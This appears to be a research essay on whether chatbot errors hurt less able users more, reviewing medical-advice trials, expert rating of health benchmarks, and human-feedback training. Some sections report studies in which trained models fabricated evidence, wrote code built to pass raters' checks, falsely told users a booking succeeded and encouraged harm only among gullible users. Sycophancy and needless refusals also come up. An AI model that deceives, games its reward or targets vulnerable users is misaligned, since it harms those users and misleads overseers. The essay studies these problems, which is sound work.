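Suppose that graduates name a relevant condition 55% of the time without a chatbot and 40% with one, while people who left school at 16 do so 40% of the time without one and 25% with one. Education makes a large difference to the scores, but the chatbot lowers both groups' scores by 15 points. The second group's score would have to fall by more than the first's to support the claim that AI errors harm the less able more.

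The study could have detected only a large difference of this kind. If half the participants were graduates, the margin of error on the difference between graduates and other participants would be at least 9 points in either direction. All the participants spoke English and had signed up to an online research platform, so the study missed many of the people who might struggle most.

Experts may also fail to get the most out of a chatbot, though probably for different reasons. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians with an LLM diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one, and worse than the LLM alone. The gap between models and users therefore doesn't show that lay people are the problem. Bean and colleagues' own study shows that lay users as a whole do much worse than a model's test scores suggest, but it doesn't show which of them do worst.

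### Newer models and real patients

The most obvious objection is that the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better.

Newer models give mixed results when tested without users. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested several versions of ChatGPT on whether cases needed emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time. Newer models were no better overall, although reasoning models improved at recognising when self-care was enough. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that GPT-5 gave both right and wrong advice on 42% of cases when the same text was entered several times. The two replies about the headache might therefore have differed even if both participants had used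 the same words.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 2026 evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. For more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms. A user who repeats a relative's reassurance could therefore get worse advice.

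Another objection is that the participants were playing patients and were not ill themselves, which could have made the task harder or easier. Real patients have more reason to take care, and they can answer questions that the story does not cover. But they may also be frightened or confused, and they don't have a written list of their symptoms.

A small study with real patients is more encouraging. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the safety rules set beforehand, though they made corrections or additions in up to six. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group and was funded by Google's parent company. Because the chatbot interviewed patients under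 supervision, the study is weak evidence of how people fare when they type a question at home and decide for themselves what to do.

Software built for assessing symptoms may do better than a general chatbot. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which such a platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of healthcare. Such tools usually ask the questions, so users don't have to guess which symptoms to mention.

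A control group that could search freely is a fair comparison for most people deciding whether to use a chatbot, because they can search too. The result may not apply to people who have no equivalent of the NHS website in their own language. For them, a chatbot that does no better than the NHS website could still be a large improvement.

*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, was designed to compare a newer chatbot with web search on a larger scale. According to its registration, 6,360 people each read one of 48 medical stories and gave a first answer, then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. Because the researchers recorded both answers, they can see who abandoned a right answer and who corrected a wrong one. But they excluded people who answered "don't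 know" or had a poor record in earlier online surveys. These rules improve the quality of the data, but they probably also remove some of the people least able to check what a chatbot tells them.

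## What do expert raters miss?

Trials with ordinary users are slow, so a new model may be released before the results are. Developers can get results faster by asking experts what a good reply should contain and checking each new model's replies against that. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. It describes a physician-led evaluation in which a worldwide network of doctors reviews sample answers, describes the ideal behaviour and looks for patterns of failure.

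### How physicians' judgements become a score

OpenAI's best-known health test is HealthBench, released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a lay user or health professional. Models generated some of the conversations, and people trying to make chatbots fail produced others. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies.

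*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes criteria that each have a requirement and a number of points, which can be negative. For a message about sudden chest pain, a physician might assign 10 points to telling the user to call an ambulance and -8 to suggesting an antacid and rest. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, then reads the reply and marks each criterion as met or not met. A reply that met both criteria would score 2 points.

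*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for setting these weights without a transparent rationale. The weights represent how much the person asking would lose from each mistake, which is *L* in the harm formula. *L* differs from person to person, but the physician has to choose one number.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. That is a lower bar than it sounds, because physicians often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians, nearly always two, judged whether a reply met a criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians doing so at random at that rate would have disagreed in 35% of cases.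 Also, if physicians all overlook the same problem, an LLM judge that agrees with them will overlook it too, so comparing their judgments cannot reveal it.

Newer tests have moved further from lay users. OpenAI launched HealthBench Professional alongside a free version of its chatbot for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The test's 525 tasks come from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and chatbots (*MDIA*, 2026). In November, *InclusionMed* (2026) screened 388 medical tests, kept four and added a private test of its own to rank current models. None of the five mainly concerns help for patients or the public. *InclusionMed* dropped the original HealthBench because it did not distinguish well enough between the eight models tested.

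The ten highest-ranked models in *InclusionMed* all did better on patient communication than on clinical decision-making, with median scores of 69.1 and 55.5 out of 100. These scores come from HealthBench Professional, where clinicians ask the questions and physicians set the criteria. A high communication score means that an answer contained what physicians thought a patient should hear, but nobody checked what patients understood from it.

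Some tests treat lay users separately. For *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians in China prepared 1,004 cases for lay users and 1,496 for professionals, each with 30 criteria. Eleven models averaged 24.1% on one set and 24.2% on the other, on a measure that gives no credit to answers meeting fewer than 10 criteria. However, the two sets contain different cases, and physicians decided what a lay user would need.

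### Errors that take a specialist to see

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 cases in which a primary care physician had written to a specialist for advice, and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. Across these cases, they listed 4,249 steps a physician might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians from a panel of 29 then rated each step from 1 to 9 on how its benefits compared with its harms for that patient.

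An AI system can go wrong on this test by recommending a harmful step or leaving out an important one. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

Lay users have little chance of noticing when a chatbot leaves out something they need. In a simplified example from Wu and colleagues, a woman with a urinary infection needs a urine test, a suitable antibiotic and advice about which symptoms should bring her back. If a chatbot leaves out the advice about symptoms, she still sees a sensible answer about tests and antibiotics. To notice the gap, she would have to know already that a fever and back pain can mean the infection has reached her kidneys.

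Even doctors outside the specialty miss things. Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write plans for the same cases, sometimes with help from GPT-5.4. This improved their plans, but they often left out appropriate steps that the chatbot had suggested. The experiment included no lay people, so we can only infer how much they would miss, though the inference is fairly safe.

The specialists also agreed with each other. For 95.5% of the steps that were clearly appropriate or clearly inappropriate, all three ratings fell within a three-point band, such as 7, 8 and 9. Three people scoring at random would do so about 19% of the time. The 95.5% figure somewhat overstates their agreement, because it leaves out the steps with middling ratings, and because a case entered the test only if every specialist who reviewed it approved the recommendations.

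But the experts were judging advice from one physician to another, and Wu and colleagues told them to consider only medical harm and ignore money. This rule is standard for such ratings and keeps them comparable, but it also means that a plan with four blood tests and a scan gets the same score whether or not the patient can pay for them.

### When the rater does not know the reader

HealthBench and NOHARM describe a patient's medical problem in varying detail, but an expert rater usually learns little about the rest of the person's life. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this missing context could change a rater's verdict. They modelled 48 questions about health and personal finance on Reddit posts, included nothing about the person asking, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

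People who said they had worked in healthcare or financial advice then invented users who might ask these questions. Each profile listed 14 facts, including income and debts. Low-vulnerability users had few problems, while high-vulnerability users had several that made each other worse, such as a chronic illness, little money and nobody to turn to. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, scored the safety of every answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user (a context-blind evaluation) and once for the user in a profile.

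When the judge had no user profile, it scored the answers at about 5, which meant "safe". It scored the same answers 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability, and about 5 on finance and 4 on health for those with medium vulnerability. For the most vulnerable users, the score fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", on both subjects and for all three models.

A blind score can be accurate on average and still hide unsafe advice to the most vulnerable users. For example, if 60% of users have low vulnerability, 30% medium and 10% high, and an answer deserves 5.5, 4.5 and 3 for those groups respectively, the average is 4.95. A developer who sees a 5 wouldn't know that one user in ten is getting unsafe advice.

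Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether users could close the gap by saying more about themselves. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. With five facts, the score for the most vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the blind score. The result was the same whether the added facts were those professionals considered most relevant or those chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. On health questions, the two groups' top five lists had an average of 4.5 facts in common.

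That overlap is surprising, given that people acting out medical scenarios often left out important symptoms. The participants here chose from a list of 14 facts, which is easier than working out unprompted what a chatbot needs to know. Real users may disclose less, which could make the remaining gap larger.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about expert raters, because the ratings came from o3, not from experts. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate o3's ratings against human ones, and they warn against relying on the exact scores. A physician who has spent years treating poor patients might have them in mind without seeing a profile. Or a profile might affect her ratings less than it affected o3's, since o3 was given a list of someone's troubles and instructed to look for risks.

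The score also depends partly on the user's situation, because the judge considered how likely an answer was to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. For someone who is ill, in debt and alone, even the best possible answer might score only 4. Kempermann and colleagues had no ideal answers to compare with, so the two-point drop does not measure how much better the chatbots could have done.

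Borgohain and Mariathas's evidence from real physicians points to a different problem, which is that raters disagree more when a conversation lacks information. A separate group of physicians had labelled some HealthBench conversations by whether they lacked information. Physicians disagreed about the reply in 28.0% of cases when information was missing or the question was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, they disagreed in 13.4%.

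Physicians disagreed most, in 30% of cases, over criteria about whether the chatbot should have asked for more context. They therefore do not all picture the same average patient and overlook everyone else. Some probably notice that information is missing and fill the gap in different ways. But missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has other causes.

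Scoring criteria can also cover a patient's circumstances. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, gives points for considering social conditions and avoiding bias. This helps if the question contains a hint about those circumstances, such as a long journey to the clinic. Otherwise, the rater can reward a chatbot for asking about transport but cannot tell whether its advice will work for this patient.

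### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

If experts fill in the gaps differently, their scores will differ. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other problems. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then each scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm.

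To measure agreement, the researchers used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

*r = A / (A + D)*

Here *A* is the variance between answers and *D* is the variance that comes from the raters, including differences in their overall strictness and disagreements about particular answers. If the raters agree perfectly, *r* is 1. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the chatbot stated its limits).

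Raters can give similar scores and still have a low *r* if the answers are close in quality. Suppose their scores typically differ by half a point from what an answer deserves, so *D* is 0.25. If the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1 point, *r* is 1 / 1.25, or 0.80, but if the standard deviation is 0.3, *r* falls to 0.09 / 0.34, or 0.26. Four well-known models wrote the answers in this study, and the psychiatrists' scores differed from their joint average by only about half a point, so some of the poor agreement may reflect answers of similar quality.

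That cannot explain the ratings for boundaries. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A gave 170 answers a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, Expert C explained that to get a good score, the chatbot had to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

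When one expert rates an answer 4 and another rates it 2, the average is 3, a score neither gave. The average also hides the reason for the low score, which concerns people with few other sources. Expert C was strict because a chatbot cannot determine how isolated its users are, what they have access to or whom they might consult. A developer who sees only the 3 cannot tell whether every expert found the answer mediocre or one thought it inadequate for people with nobody else to ask.

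More raters would make the average steadier. The agreement to expect between the averages of two panels, each with *k* raters, is

*R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

For boundaries, three raters give a reliability of 0.22, which matches what Jafari and colleagues found. Reaching 0.75, which researchers usually call excellent, would take 32 psychiatrists. A second group of 32 would rank the answers similarly, but the scores would still blend two opinions about what a chatbot should do for its users. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), Jafari makes the same objection to averaging the scores of even 1,000 experts. According to the article, when the team polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the psychiatrists' ratings of safety, empathy and correctness split almost evenly.

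Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was worst where the stakes were highest. The difference is real but modest. Scores for answers that might encourage suicide differed from the average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their broader conclusion, that the experts disagreed on principle, is better supported because the interviews match the scores.

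The results probably differ from NOHARM's largely because the raters had different tasks. Wu's specialists judged whether a specific step suited a patient whose case they had read, while the psychiatrists judged qualities such as empathy in a reply to someone they knew almost nothing about. One psychiatrist, Expert B, said of having to picture the reader, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

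### Wording that an expert reads correctly

Experts might also overlook wording that would mislead a layperson, because they already know what it means. A chatbot explaining a cancer report could write that the lymph nodes were positive. A physician knows that this means the cancer has spread to them, but a patient might take it as good news. Since the sentence is accurate, a physician rating the answer could mark a criterion such as "explains the lymph node result" as met.

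Lists cause a similar problem. If a criterion only requires an answer to mention the right condition, a list that includes it gets full credit, even though people acting out medical scenarios were bad at picking the right condition from a chatbot's suggestions.

The criteria may also reward answers that are too long for the people reading them. The experts in *WHBench* wrote 94 words on average when they answered the test questions themselves, while models typically write 200 to 500. In Zheng and colleagues' study, physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians found that these answers met only 34% of the criteria physicians had set for chatbots.

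The physicians may have been in a hurry and left out things a patient needed. Or they may have chosen the few points a patient could act on and lost points for leaving out the rest. Neither set of figures shows which explanation is right. HealthBench Professional does adjust its scores for length, which removes some of the advantage of including everything.

HealthBench has criteria for communication as well as accuracy, so its physicians were supposed to consider whether an answer was clear. They may be good at judging this, since explaining things to patients is part of their job. Researchers could test this by giving the same answers to physicians and lay people, asking the physicians what a patient would do after reading them, and asking the lay people what they would do. Neither NOHARM nor the psychiatric study included lay readers, and HealthBench's scores come from an LLM judge applying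 physicians' criteria.

The mole experiment came closer than any of these, because it showed that written reasons dermatologists had rated poor could still help lay people. So experts' opinion of an explanation can be a weak guide to its effect. But the dermatologists rated the quality of the reasons and did not try to predict their effect, so the experiment does not show that they would have predicted it wrongly.

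### Do experts systematically miss these failures?

Averaging experts' scores reduces the effect of their individual mistakes, but not of systematic mistakes they all share. If 25 experts each misjudge an answer by about a point, some too high and some too low, their average will typically be off by only 0.2 points (1 divided by the square root of 25). But suppose they all picture a reader with a regular doctor and some savings, and so score the answer 2 points too high for someone who has neither. Their average will also be 2 points too high for that person, and adding more experts who make the same assumption will not help.

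The disagreement among the psychiatrists is mostly evidence of the first kind, or of differences in values. One of the three worried a great deal about isolated users, so the experts as a group did not miss the problem, but averaging their ratings hid it.

A missing profile is more likely to cause a mistake that raters share, because none of them has it. But the 2-point estimate comes from a language model. Real physicians disagreed with each other when information was missing, and the evidence doesn't show whether they lean towards calling answers safe. It is also unclear how often experts overlook misleading wording. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that expert raters systematically miss the failures that matter most to people who are less able to check answers.

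There is good support for the weaker claim that many tests would not reveal these failures even if the experts could see them. The raters usually don't know who will read the answer, NOHARM's raters were told to ignore costs, and none of the five tests in *InclusionMed*'s ranking is mainly about helping patients. These are choices about how to use experts, and test designers could change them without losing what experts contribute. Lay readers can report how they understood an answer, such as taking "positive" to mean good news, but experts are needed to notice what it left out, such as a warning about the reader's kidneys.

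## Would raters without expertise catch more of these failures?

If experts can't tell how patients will react to an answer, developers could ask patients to rate it. People on low incomes would notice advice that assumes savings, and people who read English slowly would notice a paragraph they couldn't follow. But nobody can mark down an error they don't see, so a model trained on these ratings learns to write more answers whose errors go unnoticed.

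### How a blind spot becomes a preference

Suppose a chatbot drafts two answers to a question about a rash. In the right one, the chatbot says that the rash could be either of two conditions and that a doctor should look at it. In the wrong one, it confidently diagnoses eczema and recommends a cream. Suppose also that a lay rater notices the error 40% of the time and then chooses the right answer. The other 60% of the time, both answers look fine to her, and she chooses the wrong one because it sounds surer.

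In general, suppose a rater detects the error with probability *d* and otherwise prefers the more confident answer with probability *s*. If the wrong answer is the more confident one, she chooses it (1 − *d*)*s* of the time. When *d* is 40%, she chooses it in most comparisons only if *s* is above 83%, so a rater who misses most errors may still choose the right answer more often. She will do so whenever she catches more than half of the errors, however strongly she prefers confident answers.

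If 101 raters like the one in the example vote independently, the wrong answer wins about 98% of the time.

Training can exaggerate the preference too, although the standard method penalises a model for straying far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the odds of a wrong answer become

*new odds = old odds × (w / (1 − w))^(1/β)*

where *w* is the share of comparisons that the wrong answer wins and *β* sets how tightly the developer holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If *w* is 60% and *β* is 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise 58-fold. A model that gave the wrong answer one time in ten would now give it 87% of the time. If the rater caught 60% of errors instead of 40%, *w* would be 40%, and the same training would cut the wrong answer to about one time in 500.

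Real training stops well short of this limit and covers many questions at once, so the example shows the direction of the change more reliably than its size. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in preference data carries over into a model's behaviour.

### Confident wording hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo measured how much wording affects what raters notice. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes telling them to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors and were told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves.

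| Style | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. Even if the crowdworkers were right about every answer they marked as wrong, they caught little more than half the errors in cautious answers and less than a tenth of those in authoritative ones.

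The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the true error rates may differ less between styles than those in the last column. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so there was less in them to get wrong. But the gap between what the crowdworkers and the researchers found in authoritative answers is far too large to be due to chance.

A separate group scored the answers for overall quality, as raters do when a developer collects training data. More assertive answers scored higher, with a correlation of 0.68. In an earlier part of the study, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Lay raters may therefore be good at catching needless refusals, which some models have given more often to people who seem uneducated.

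### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a developer trains on judgements like these. They trained small models to write short programs, and to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice.

The researchers used stand-ins for human judgement to set the reward. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

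Paid raters then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 people (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) had three minutes per question. For the programming task, 10 computer science and engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Rise in raters' approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
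|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task, but raters approved their work more often and accepted many more of their mistakes. In both versions of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that raters caught fell from more than half to about a third. In the example of the rash, *d* was assumed to be a fixed trait of the rater, but training can lower it.

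The raters put in as much effort after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on passages both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The reading model invented evidence before and after training, but its early inventions were sometimes nonsense, while later ones included convincing statistics. The programming model learned to write tangled code that passed the raters' own tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's clearer attempt at the same problem passed 58% but failed the first test a rater tried.

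When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and misled raters far less. This suggests that the reward was flawed, and that training would have worked with better judgements.

Raters without expertise seem unlikely to catch more of these failures, but the study doesn't show that they would make the problem worse. Its raters were experienced readers and programmers, and the researchers did not compare them with less able ones.

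### When users supply the feedback

Developers can also train on feedback from chatbot users, such as thumbs-up clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models this way in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate the users.

In one scenario, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They could not see the failure and tended to give poor feedback when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. This resembles a rater missing an error, except that no user could have caught this one at the time.

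In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use or theft. The researchers designed 98% of the users to reward sensible advice and 2% to reward encouragement. After training, the model encouraged the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by their background details, which in most versions suggested that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to target the 2% when their details did not reveal this.

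An average score can easily miss harm concentrated in a small group of users. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 1% of all users before training. After training, it gives them to 80% of susceptible users, who make up about 2% of all users, and still to 1% of the rest. The overall rate rises to only 2.6%. In a test with 500 typical conversations, harmful replies would rise from about 5 to 13, which could be due to chance.

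The average quality of replies can rise even when a few users get much worse ones. If training raises quality by 0.1 points on a seven-point scale for 98% of users and lowers it by 3 points for the other 2%, the mean goes up by about 0.04. If the test questions contain no personal details, the model may never show the behaviour. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training raised models' scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

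The experiment shows that a model can find users who would reward harmful replies, if such users exist. It can't show how many there are, because no real people took part. Being gullible is also different from being unable to check a reply, though the same people may often be both. The danger is smaller with paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater and can only learn what works on raters in general.

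### What newer studies add

The models in these experiments are now old, and later work only partly supports this account. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%. In one of the paper's tests, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true).

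In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned from example answers, but before any preference training, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

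This is good evidence that changing the raters would not remove most sycophancy from these models. It is less directly relevant to Wen's result, because Yang and colleagues measured how often models give in to users or flatter them, while Wen measured how often people accept a model's mistakes. A model could become less sycophantic and still get better at making its errors look right.

Who does the rating also seems to matter. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three sets of preference data agreed with the user. The share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and by 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study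 differences in values.

Some of that preference is reasonable, because a user who is right should be told so. But when users made unjustified claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena margin also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high.

These figures are a reason not to simply let users rate the answers to their own questions. But they don't show that the voters knew less than the annotators, because the two groups saw different questions and answers and had different instructions. A person who asks whether she was right to read her partner's messages may also prefer a reassuring answer more strongly than a stranger would, regardless of how much either of them knows.

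### Non-experts supervise and experts check

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to study this with existing models. Researchers choose a subject in which a model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, including written help. When the non-experts think they have succeeded, the experts check the result. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

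In the online discussion of the proposal, one commenter worried about getting something "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". Cotra agreed that the experts should stay entirely out of the training. If they corrected the model, nobody would learn whether the non-experts could have managed alone. The experts would still need to check the result afterwards to find out whether the non-experts had been fooled.

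Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They simplified it by using known answers in place of experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help and another 100 without it.

| | People alone | Best result for the model alone | People with the model | Estimate for experts |
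|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions on many subjects | 57% | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| Questions on a long story, five-minute limit | 49% | 67% | 77% | 94% |

In Bowman's study, people using the chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. But in the medical scenarios, people using a chatbot did much worse than the chatbot alone. Bowman's participants had the advantage of fully written questions, so they could not leave out a symptom. They also learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could work out which tricks exposed mistakes, such as restarting the conversation and asking about each option separately.

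The researchers excluded the results of two people who beat the model without help. The remaining eight still accepted some confident falsehoods. On the exam questions where their combined vote had the highest confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

People who create software by describing it to a chatbot are in a similar position if they can't read the code. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies Cotra's design to them.

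### Do debate and criticism help?

Researchers can have two chatbots argue opposite sides for a lay judge, instead of leaving the judge to question one, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 507 judgements by non-experts on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half the participants began with a mistaken view of the topic.

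Judges chose the true statement over a false one 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the best results, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate improved judges' accuracy, but more than half of the gain only brought them from below chance up to the 50% they would have scored by guessing. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates and 80 had a single adviser. With groups that small, the 9-point difference in their final scores could be luck. The single adviser was also much less accurate than most chatbots, since someone who believed everything it said would have scored about 50%.

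Raters without expertise may catch more of these failures if a critic points out flaws. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. In three of five model pairings, adding a critic cut the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

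The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of trusting them. Lay users may find that checking hard. Anyone can run a program to see whether it crashes when a list is empty, as a critic claims, but a patient told that a treatment plan ignores a drug interaction has no way to tell whether the critic or the plan is right. Elasky and colleagues tested no people, so this is only a guess.

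Arguments can also be too difficult for the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of debating. This format beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest AI judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

Help from an AI sometimes makes raters worse. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a case in which three unaided raters were all right and three who saw an AI's suggestions were all wrong. The suggestions gave a reason for each answer but did not show how confident the AI was in either. To use raters' time well, a system can send them only the cases where a model is unsure, as *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) did with 611 fact-checking examples, and such a system would send this case to a person. The researchers chose the case as an illustration, so it doesn't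 show how often AI help makes raters worse.

### What experts and lay readers can each establish

Without someone who already knew the right answer, none of these experiments could have shown whether the judges had improved. When no answer key exists, experts have to supply the right answer. Experts are fallible, as the psychiatrists' disagreement about chatbot answers showed, but raters who can't detect errors can't establish that an answer is free of them.

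Lay readers can still show what they take an answer to mean and what they would do next. Asking which answer they prefer would miss much of this, since students found a flattering chatbot just as helpful as one that helped them more. For example, a developer could show parents three answers about a child's fever and ask what they would do, while a paediatrician checks the advice.

| Answer | Is the advice right? (paediatrician) | Share of parents who would follow it as written |
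|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 60% |
| B | Yes | 90% |
| C | No | 90% |

The paediatrician gives A and B the same verdict, and the parents respond to B and C in the same way. Making A clearer would help more children get the right care, but making C clearer would only lead more parents to follow bad advice.

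## What changes to chatbots and to their evaluation would help?

Most remedies for AI errors give users an aid, such as a warning, a link or a lesson. People who can already check answers usually get more out of these aids, so a remedy can reduce errors on average and still widen the gap between them and other users. Stopping wrong answers before they reach anyone avoids this problem but creates others.

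### Hedges and refusals

Readers can act on a hedge like "I'm not sure, but..." without knowing anything about the subject. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges made people less confident in its answers and less likely to follow them. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people accepted fewer wrong answers, though the effect depended on how the hedge was phrased.

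How much a hedge helps people depends on whether they can check the answer elsewhere. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and hedges on 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. Someone who can call a pharmacist can check all 15 hedged answers, discard the 6 wrong ones and keep the 9 right ones. Someone with nobody to ask can avoid those 6 errors only by discarding the 9 right answers too.

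More detailed warnings about uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty ratings for single words, for the relations an answer asserts, and for the whole answer. Ratings for single words made people agree with the AI more. Ratings for relations made them open fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they treated the ratings as a substitute for checking.

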